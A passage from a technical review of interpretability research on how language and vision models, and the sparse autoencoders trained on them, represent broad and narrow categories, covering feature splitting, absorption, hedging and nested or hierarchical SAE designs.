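Older methods such as word2vec give each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Nava and Wyart proved that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in a balanced tree, the strongest contrasts among these vectors separate broad branches, and weaker ones separate the branches inside them. For example, if organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, the fitted curve gives a strength of about 2.7 for the contrast between plants and animals and about 1.8 for the contrast between birds and fish. A space with too few dimensions for every contrast would keep the broad ones and lose the narrow ones.

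They compared these predictions with word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's token vectors on many small trees from WordNet. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Some of the trees came from under "cognition", so the pattern extends beyond animals and other concrete things. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also came close to the 90-degree angles in Park and colleagues' formula.

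If this explanation is correct, the levels in Gemma's vectors come from how people write, not from the labels that researchers later apply. But a model could acquire these levels without any special mechanism for hierarchies, and without using "animal" as a step in working out what to say about dogs. The analysis also leaves out words with several meanings, and it covers only the vectors for single tokens, not the activations in intermediate layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) extended the question to those layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. They found that a linear transformation can predict a model's representation of the broader category from its representation of the narrower one.

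### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

The order in which a network learns also affects which levels of category it represents. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) analyses a network that learns to list the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. The paper uses a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, because how such a network learns can be worked out exactly.

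The theory breaks the training data into separate distinctions, each of which links a contrast between things to a contrast between their properties. A distinction has a strength *s*, which is larger when more things and more properties follow it. If *a* is how much of the distinction the network has learned so far, then

rate of change of *a* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ,

where τ is a constant that sets the overall speed of learning. Training starts with *a* close to zero, so progress is slow at first, then rapid, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

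Suppose the network learns about Labradors, poodles, Siamese cats and Persian cats. All four share one property, the dogs share another, the cats share another, and each breed has one of its own. The distinction between dogs and cats has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), and the distinction between the two dog breeds has a strength of 1. The network therefore takes about 1.7 times as long to distinguish the breeds as to distinguish dogs from cats. It learns the broad distinction first because both breeds of dog provide evidence for it. If each breed had ten properties of its own, the strengths would be 3.46 and 3.16, and the network would learn both distinctions at almost the same time.

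This resembles Rogers and Patterson's account of semantic dementia, in which broad knowledge survives longest. It also parallels Nava and Wyart's result, although they point out that Saxe and colleagues' theory concerns networks that learn from given answers, while word vectors are learned from text alone. Real models aren't linear and their data don't form balanced trees, so the theory describes a general tendency rather than exact timing. A failed "Labrador" probe could therefore mean that a small or briefly trained model has not learned breeds, even if it represents dogs well.

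### Changing the level of the training labels

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested whether training labels affect which levels of category an image network represents. They compared a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 mostly narrow labels with one of the same design trained on Wang and Cottrell's 308 basic-level labels. They also trained two more networks, each first on one kind of label and then with the other kind added.

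The network with narrow labels put dogs into several separate clusters, while the one with basic labels put them in one. The network with basic labels also clearly separated natural things from artificial ones, although the labels did not mark that distinction. The researchers checked how well each network's similarities between images predicted people's ratings of 7,140 pairs.

| Training labels | Variation in human ratings explained |
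|---|---|
| Narrow only | 38% |
| Basic only | 57% |
| Basic, then narrow added | 41% |
| Narrow, then basic added | 57% |

From these figures, basic labels seem to make a network's similarities more like people's. But they aren't necessary, because an earlier network of a different design had done about as well with narrow labels alone. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-label network themselves but downloaded the narrow-label one already trained.

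They also simulated an experiment in which people learn a new word, "dax", from pictures of Dalmatians. After seeing one Dalmatian, people tend to apply the word to other dogs too, but they do so less after seeing three. The network trained only on narrow labels extended the word to other breeds very weakly, and the other three networks extended it more strongly. All four extended it less after three examples, but the researchers had built this effect into the formula by multiplying distances by the number of examples.

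In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained small networks on photographs from 30 basic categories, such as banana and van, which they also grouped into ten superordinate categories, such as fruit and vehicle. They froze each trained network and tested whether they could identify a picture's category at both levels from the final activations. In one test, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, much like a probe. In the other, they averaged the activations for each category and assigned each new picture to the category with the nearest average.

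| Training labels | Superordinate, classifier | Basic, classifier | Superordinate, nearest average | Basic, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 90% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| Superordinate only | 93% | 80% | 89% | 66% |
| Basic, then superordinate | 94% | 85% | 91% | 78% |
| Superordinate, then basic | 93% | 86% | 90% | 81% |

A classifier could identify basic categories 80 per cent of the time from the activity of a network that had never received the label "banana", compared with about 3 per cent by guessing. A probe could therefore find a level other than the one used in training. The training labels did affect how prominent each level was, since accuracy dropped to 66 per cent with a simpler method based on averages. The measured gap between the networks trained on one level also depended on the method, at 7 percentage points with the classifier and 14 with averages.

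The network that learned superordinate labels before basic ones was also generally the best at recognising noisy or blurred pictures. But the network sometimes did about as well when Ahn and colleagues trained it first on random groups, such as flutes, lemons and lions, and then on basic labels. Part of the benefit must therefore come from starting with any coarse grouping, so it is poor evidence that "fruit" or "mammal" is a natural level for the network.

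Networks can also form broader groups from narrow labels. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues measured which neurons tend to be active together in image classifiers and used the results to arrange the classes in a tree. For a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the similarity between two classes in the network correlated with their closeness in WordNet at 0.43 or 0.54, depending on the method. Adding broader labels during training raised these correlations to 0.48 and 0.61. In tests with a smaller set of pictures, an untrained network gave the tree least like WordNet's. However, the names on these trees came from WordNet, so the method could not have found a grouping that WordNet lacks.

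### A vision model trained without category labels

DINOv2, an image model from Meta, provides a different kind of test because it learned from pictures without category labels. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on each of the model's 40 layers. Each SAE had 12,288 features and was trained on the part of the layer's activations that summarises the whole picture. The researchers used ImageNet's labels only to measure the results.

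For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the lowest WordNet category containing them all. Two measures describe the match:

height = average number of steps from the active classes up to that category

coverage = number of active classes / number of ImageNet classes in that category.

Height indicates how general a feature may be, and coverage indicates whether it responds to the whole category or only part of it. One feature in layer 24 was active on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, so the lowest category containing all seven had about 59 classes. Coverage is informative only for features active on several classes, because a feature for a single class always has a coverage of 1.

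In the early layers, this summary contained almost no information about the picture. In layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. Coverage improved in later layers, and by layer 36 there were 90 features that completely covered a category of several classes. They included features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers match the hierarchy better, which contradicts these results.

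The 90 features are good evidence that groups broader than an ImageNet class can appear without anyone supplying them as labels. But they make up under 1 per cent of the dictionary, and the named examples are small groups. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, for instance, so a feature can cover "whale" by responding to just two similar-looking classes. The examples don't establish that DINOv2 has features for categories as broad as "animal".

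Both measures also depend on the levels of ImageNet's labels. A feature for black Labradors would count as a single-class feature for Labradors, because ImageNet has no narrower label. A feature for every dog and one species of wolf would have to cover all the canines to score 1, so one extra class can make a nearly perfect "dog" feature look both broader and less complete.

### Do models and people divide things in the same places?

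A model with several levels of categories may not have the same levels as people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments, in which people had judged which things belong to categories such as furniture and birds, and how typical they are. Grouping the models' word vectors by similarity produced groups that matched the human categories better than chance. But the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", was only weakly related to how typical people considered the item to be.

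The match on categories supports the idea that models and people agree on some broad boundaries, but it doesn't show that models have a basic level. The researchers set the number of groups to the number of human categories, so the comparison could not show whether the models would have divided the words more finely or more coarsely on their own. Most of the categories were also superordinate.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious claim, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. For example, to predict how a gas will affect things around it, one needs its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind, including neural networks, to arrive at the same summaries, and expects most ordinary human concepts to be among them. If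 he is right, human labels should correspond to much of what a model represents.

Even then, the hypothesis would not determine which level to use. A summary's usefulness depends on what someone needs to predict. A driver may need to know only that an animal is on the road, while a vet may need to know the breed. "Animal" and "Labrador" could both be natural abstractions, and a label set with only "dog" would miss both.

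Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) argued in *Natural Abstractions* that the hypothesis's mathematical results did not yet establish its main claims, that important terms lacked precise definitions, and that too few experiments had been done. The evidence from image models is mixed. DINOv2's features for whales and woodwinds fit the hypothesis, because the model learned those groups without labels. But Peterson and colleagues kept the network design and pictures the same, and changing only the labels changed whether dogs formed one group or several.

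## What decides how broad or narrow a sparse autoencoder's features are?

How broad or narrow an SAE's features are depends on the size of the dictionary, how often a concept occurs in the text, and how strongly the training rule favours sparsity. People's naming habits cannot set the level, because an SAE never sees labels during training. Researchers have measured these effects directly, but mostly with place names, spelling and artificial data, so applying the results to categories such as fraud takes some inference.

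### How one San Francisco feature became eleven

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for features with similar directions across them. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. The model was the same each time, so the difference in how narrow the features were came from the dictionary.

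Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones reduces the reconstruction error. A single San Francisco feature adds the same direction to every passage about the city, varying only in amount, so it can't reproduce the differences between a passage about Alcatraz island and one about the Presidio, a park. Separate features for the two places can capture those differences without necessarily increasing the sparsity penalty, because only one of them has to be active on each passage.

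The narrower features do not always form a taxonomy. In the largest dictionary, the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio have directions close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature's. These places are related to San Francisco by location, so a label set organized only by kind would not put them under the city.

How broad or narrow a feature looks depends on which activations researchers count, as it did for the neurons that Dalal and colleagues tested. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but some weaker ones are on similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The feature therefore looks specific to one bridge if researchers count only the strongest activations, but closer to "landmarks" if they include weaker ones.

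Templeton and colleagues tested how broad another feature was by varying the input. The feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python code. That example alone would fit the description "spelling mistakes" just as well as "errors in code". The feature also activated on the same mistake in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

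Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had features by giving Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features most active on the phrase's last token. Sonnet described each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. By this test, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs. Sonnet could list every borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it knew about boroughs for which the researchers found no feature.

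The 60 per cent figure partly reflects how the test worked. If a feature responded to only one borough but Sonnet described it as "districts of London", the test would have counted that borough as missing. It would also have overlooked any feature outside the five most active.

The researchers next compared 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Concepts that appeared often in the training text usually had features, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was always slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

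| Dictionary | Share of features that were live | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 65% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 35% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The count of live features is uncertain, because some features that seemed dead may just have been very specific. A feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would have only about a one in ten chance of activating in the sample.

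*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple model of why frequency matters. If a concept appears in a share *p* of inputs, the SAE incurs an error of 1 each time when it has no feature for the concept, or a smaller penalty, λ, for the feature's activity when it has one. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by *p*(1 − λ), and an SAE with room for *N* features does best by covering the *N* most common concepts. If the *k*th most common concept is about *k* times rarer than the most common one, the rarest concept with a feature will have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*N*. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggested as an explanation for their result.

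A narrow category can never be more common than the broader one that contains it, since every mention of a Labrador is also a mention of a dog. As a dictionary grows, it should therefore gain features for broad categories before narrow ones, but at different rates for different subjects. One dictionary might have features for individual dog breeds but only a general feature for beetles, because people write more about dogs. ImageNet's labels are similarly uneven, but because of a choice its creators made.

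An SAE's reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Each feature is broader than the city, but together they identify it. A researcher who looks for one feature per label would report that the SAE does not represent New York City, while a probe trained on all the features could still detect it.

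The researchers also could not tell whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text or in the SAE's, because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own. If the SAE's text is what matters, researchers could get narrower features for a subject by adding more text about it to the SAE's training data.

### Why a broad feature can miss narrow cases

A broad category may be common enough to have its own feature, but that feature may be unreliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that training an SAE for sparsity causes feature absorption, in which a broad feature does not activate on cases that a narrower feature covers.

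A small calculation shows why. Suppose the activations for most dogs are **d** and those for Labradors are **d** + **l**, where **d** and **l** are perpendicular and have length 1. If the SAE has a "dog" feature with direction **d** and a "Labrador" feature with direction **l**, it needs both to reconstruct the activations for a Labrador. Each feature is active with strength 1, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

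Now suppose the Labrador feature has the direction (**d** + **l**)/√2 instead, which also has length 1. It can reconstruct a Labrador alone, with an activation of √2:

√2 × (**d** + **l**)/√2 = **d** + **l**.

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is now about 1.41 instead of 2. The saving depends on the dog feature being inactive on Labradors. An SAE can achieve this because the weights that determine how active a feature is are separate from the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. If the dog feature uses the weights **d** − **l**, its activation is

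(**d** − **l**) · **d** = 1 for other dogs

(**d** − **l**) · (**d** + **l**) = 1 − 1 = 0 for Labradors.

In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the direction of the narrow feature can be longer than 1, so the penalty falls further, from 2 to 1. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used a penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, which gives 1.41 whether or not the direction is longer than 1.

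The argument requires that each category contribute its own direction and that the narrow category never occur without the broad one. Park and colleagues reported perpendicular contributions for WordNet categories in Gemma, which supports the first condition, and the second holds for any true subcategory. Absorption should therefore be possible at any level of a taxonomy. Some SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Absorption helps these SAEs too, because it frees one of those activations for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues observed it in an SAE of this kind.

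If dogs account for 10 per cent of tokens and Labradors for 2 per cent, a dog feature that is inactive on Labradors misses a fifth of its cases. In an artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, a broad concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs and a narrow one in 5 per cent. The broad feature was inactive whenever the narrow concept was present, so it also missed a fifth of its cases.

Reading the texts that activate the dog feature would not reveal the gap, because all of those texts are about dogs. Testing the feature on new texts would reveal it only if some of them mentioned Labradors. If more breeds had their own features, and together made up 8 of the 10 per cent, the dog feature might be active on only a fifth of dogs. The missing cases would tend to be the common breeds, since those get their own features first.

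### Evidence from the first letters of words

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in real language models using the first letters of words, because a program can check every answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the SAE feature most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

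None of these features identified first letters as well as the probes did. One feature that appeared to represent "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a feature is right when active with how many of the correct cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.) But this feature was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A different feature, which responded to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

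The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S feature, so it added about as much of the probe's direction as the S feature normally would.

To test whether the model used the component of the "short" feature along the probe's direction, the researchers turned off features one at a time. Turning off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than turning off any other. When they removed that component before turning off the feature, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter from a feature that would naturally be labeled "short".

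The researchers also measured how often this happened. They counted a case as absorption when the probe identified the letter, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the effect is spread across several features or the main feature is weakened but still active.

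Sparsity also changed how broad the features seemed. In SAEs with few active features per token, a first-letter feature was active mostly on words that began with its letter, but it missed many of them. In SAEs with many active features per token, it was active on more of those words, but also on many that began with other letters. So even with the same model and text, the same label could be too broad for a feature in one SAE and too narrow for its counterpart in another.

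Splitting can happen without absorption. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l. A probe that used both features identified the letter much better than a probe that used either one alone. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because the two features are easy to find and each has a clear meaning. Absorption is harder to deal with because the exceptions seem arbitrary and may be spread over many single-word features.

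The SAE's design makes a large difference. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) compared five standard designs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same training data. The designs' average absorption scores on the first-letter task ranged from 11 to 55 per cent.

These are strong demonstrations that absorption happens, but spelling is an unusual subject. Few people would think of "short" as a kind of S-word the way a Labrador is a kind of dog, so the rates for first letters are not estimates of how often a dog feature misses Labradors or a deception feature misses insurance fraud.

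### Small dictionaries mix levels together

Absorption increases with dictionary size, but small dictionaries have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an SAE has too few features to separate two related concepts, it tends to mix part of one into the feature for the other.

Suppose one dog in five is a Labrador, with the same activations as before, but the SAE has only one feature for all dogs. A feature with direction **d** would reconstruct other dogs perfectly but miss **l** on every Labrador, for an average squared error of 0.20. Adding a little of **l** to the direction makes the reconstruction slightly worse for other dogs but better for Labradors. If the feature uses the same weights for detection and reconstruction, the average squared error is lowest, at about 0.15, when the direction has about 0.24 times as much **l**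 as **d**. The researchers found a ratio of about a quarter in an experiment with the same proportions. They call this mixing *feature hedging*.

Hedging can make a broad feature look narrow. In the example, the feature activates at about 1.20 on Labradors and 0.97 on other dogs. A person or language model that read just the strongest examples would see only Labradors and might name the feature after them, although it is active on every dog. Real activations vary more, so the effect would usually be weaker.

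Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the original features with those of a copy that had the same extra training but no new features. The new features should leave the original ones unchanged unless there is hedging, in which case the original features should lose whatever belongs to the new ones, and their directions should move along the new directions. The original features did move along the new directions, and more than they moved along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it appeared in every SAE tested.

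Hedging requires only that two concepts tend to occur together, or tend not to, so it could affect overlapping categories such as harm and crime as well as levels of one taxonomy. A small dictionary mixes categories, while a large one is more likely to have broad features with gaps, so changing the dictionary's size mostly exchanges one problem for the other. Proposed designs for learning several levels at once have to deal with both.

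### No single dictionary has the right features

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true units and so settle which level is correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete, and impossible to break down further.

To test for completeness, the researchers added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method called *SAE stitching*. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error increases, the SAE already had that information, and its reconstruction now includes it twice. In the second case, the researchers replaced the similar features already in the smaller SAE with the new one. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features,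 and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new relative to the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. A larger SAE therefore adds new subjects as well as dividing old ones, as the earthquake features in Claude also suggested.

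The remaining features were often narrower versions of earlier ones, but some closely resembled several earlier features. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations and activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but its features are not more basic parts of the model. "Blue square" is also narrower than both "blue" and "square", so it has no single place in a taxonomy.

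To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Some of these parts are broader categories that contain Einstein or rugby, while others are associations or facts about spelling.

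GPT-4o-mini picked out the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time using descriptions of its parts, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so a narrow feature may contain something that no combination of broader ones captures. The study also covered only two fairly small models, and its dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude.

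Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is sensible when researchers know how broad or narrow the features should be. It is less helpful in a search for unexpected features, because they don't know the right level in advance and any one size may miss some of those features.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude that splitting cannot always separate a narrow category from the rest of a broader one, however many features the SAE has. They treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when some combination of features is active on exactly that set. In a standard SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so several features together can mark off only a region without dents or holes. If working dogs lie on two sides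 of the "dog" region with pets between them, any such region that contains all the working dogs must also contain some pets.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

All these results treat a concept as a single direction, but some concepts may need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles for calculations, such as working out which day falls a given number of days after Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular shape, as its title indicates, and re-examines the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts that express uncertainty between two days.

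How to interpret a "Monday" feature depends on how the model represents the days of the week. If each day has its own direction, the feature corresponds to a unit in the model. If the days are points on a continuous circle, the feature may cover only one stretch of it, and a feature from an SAE of another size might cover a different stretch.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to divide a circle into such stretches. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct any point on it. A point halfway between up and right needs an activation of about 0.71 from each of those two features, for a total of 1.41. A feature pointing straight at it would need an activation of only 1. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way, but here the extra features may not correspond to any narrower category. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from an artificial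 circle, the SAEs kept improving until they had dozens of features for it.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the standard training rule prefers this kind of solution under certain conditions. If one feature at a time has to reconstruct a concept to within an error ε, the number of features needed grows at least in proportion to

(*t*/ε)^(*D* − 1),

where *t* is the concept's distance from the centre and *D* is its number of dimensions. If *t* is ten times ε, each extra dimension multiplies this minimum by ten. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE in which each unit can cover several dimensions. In their comparison on GPT-2, it had an absorption score of about 5 per cent, less than half that of the best standard design.

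Real SAEs seem to fall between the two extremes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) distinguish a compact group of features that together represent the whole shape from a larger set in which each feature covers a small part. They found that trained SAEs mix these solutions, so the shape is rarely visible in any one feature. They recommend searching for groups of related features instead of interpreting each one alone. A broad concept could therefore be present in an SAE as a group of features even when each feature looks narrow.

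Dividing up common concepts could also leave fewer features for rare ones. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common concept had a shape that an SAE could divide almost without limit, and every other concept needed only one feature. An SAE with 100 million features then found only 3 million concepts, because it used nearly all its other features on the common one. A researcher who relied on the frequency threshold would greatly overestimate how many rare concepts such an SAE could find.

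Whether this happens in real models depends on the shapes of their concepts. When Michaud and colleagues used artificial points that varied in both distance from the centre and position around it, the SAEs did not divide the shape and soon stopped improving with more features. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that all points are the same distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues left open whether real language models are closer to the varying-distance case or the fixed-distance one.

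## Can sparse autoencoders be made to find several levels at once?

With an ordinary SAE, researchers must choose between a small dictionary, which tends to mix levels, and a large one, in which broad features may have gaps. Several newer designs aim to learn broad and narrow features in a single training run. None of them uses human labels during training, so they give only indirect evidence about the effects of label level. They show whether one SAE could have features for "animal", "dog" and "Labrador" at the same time, which would give a label at any of these levels a feature to match.

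### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The features had a fixed order and formed five nested dictionaries, which contained the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536 features.

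At each training step, the SAE computes its feature activations and keeps only the strongest. It then reconstructs the model's activations from the first 2,048 features alone and measures the error. Next it adds the contributions of the following 4,096 features and measures the error again, continuing until it has used the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the five errors,

loss = |**x** − **x̂**₂₀₄₈|² + |**x** − **x̂**₆₁₄₄|² + … + |**x** − **x̂**₆₅₅₃₆|²,

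where each **x̂** is the reconstruction from that many features. A further term helps to prevent features from becoming permanently inactive. The first 2,048 features affect all five errors, so they do best by covering things that come up often. The last features affect only one error and can specialise.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this should protect broad features. Most dogs had the activations **d** and Labradors had **d** + **l**, where **d** and **l** are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose the smaller dictionary contains a dog feature and only the larger one adds a Labrador feature. If the dog feature is inactive on Labradors, the larger dictionary can still reconstruct them perfectly, but the smaller one has no active feature for them, so its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If the dog feature stays active, the smaller dictionary misses only **l**, and its error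 is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every Labrador, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds no error.

This protection works only if the two features first appear in different dictionaries. If "dog" and "Labrador" are both among the first 2,048 features, every dictionary contains both, and absorption brings no extra penalty. The choice of dictionary sizes therefore affects which levels the SAE keeps apart. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which would separate more pairs at some point, but fixed sizes did slightly better on Gemma.

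Hedging could also occur in the smallest dictionary, since it has few features. The larger dictionaries counteract this because they have a separate Labrador feature and work best when the dog feature contains only what all dogs share.

### What the nested design preserved

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a narrow feature never occurred without its parent. A standard SAE showed absorption, but a Matryoshka SAE kept the broad features active and recovered the original directions almost exactly.

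They found the same problem in a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for the two names and also a general feature for female words that was active on both.

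The researchers repeated Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test for absorption on Gemma. With 40 features active per token on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard one. The standard SAE also typically split each letter across three features, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variation in the model's activations (70 per cent compared with 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

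A more direct test than spelling comes from *HiPACE* (2026), which uses families of WordNet categories. For a broad category with *K* narrower ones, it computes

gap = parent's score − (sum of the children's scores)/*K*,

where each score measures how closely the SAE's directions match a direction taken from the model's activations for that category. If "dog" scored 0.5 and three breeds scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the gap would be −0.3, meaning that the SAE represented the breeds better than the broader category.

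Bussmann and colleagues also tested their SAEs on 35 classification tasks, including identifying a person's profession and a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they trained a classifier on the single most relevant feature. The Matryoshka SAEs did better than the standard ones at every level of sparsity, so at least some ordinary labels matched one of their features more closely. But the researchers did not compare broad and narrow versions of the same label.

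### Nested limits on activity

Another design keeps the dictionary whole and varies how many features can be active. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) proposed it in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* because they considered a single fixed limit too rigid. In a version that other researchers later tested, the SAE had to reconstruct each picture from its 64 most active features, then from the top 128, and so on up to all 6,144. Errors counted more when the SAE used fewer features.

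In this design, no fixed set of features has to be broad, because a feature can be among the strongest 64 on one picture and not on another. The looser limits also leave room for "dog" and "Labrador" to be active together, so the SAE probably gains less by switching off "dog". With nested dictionary sizes, by contrast, the limit on active features can stay as tight as in an ordinary SAE, and the smaller dictionaries push the SAE to keep "dog" active.

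### Explicit parents and children

Neither design records which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this relationship into the network. Each feature of a top-level SAE has its own small SAE, usually with 16 or 64 narrower features. The small SAE runs only when its parent feature is active, and then contributes only one feature.

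The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed:

corgi = dog + (what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs).

The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, so the broad features have to be useful by themselves. A child can never be active without its parent, which rules out ordinary absorption between the two. However, the SAE can still learn a separate top-level feature for corgis, which could absorb cases from "dog". In tests on Gemma 2-2B, absorption of first-letter features fell but did not disappear.

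The child features are often not subtypes of their parent. A "marriage" feature had "divorce" and "engagement" among its children, and a "Bay Area" feature had "Stanford". These groupings are sensible, but a researcher who read them as a taxonomy would wrongly conclude, for example, that divorce is a type of marriage.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, linked four SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features. Every 5,000 training steps, they assigned each feature to the most similar one in the next smaller SAE, leaving out the 20 per cent with the weakest matches. An extra term in the loss penalised the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's,

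|parent − (child₁ + child₂ + …)|².

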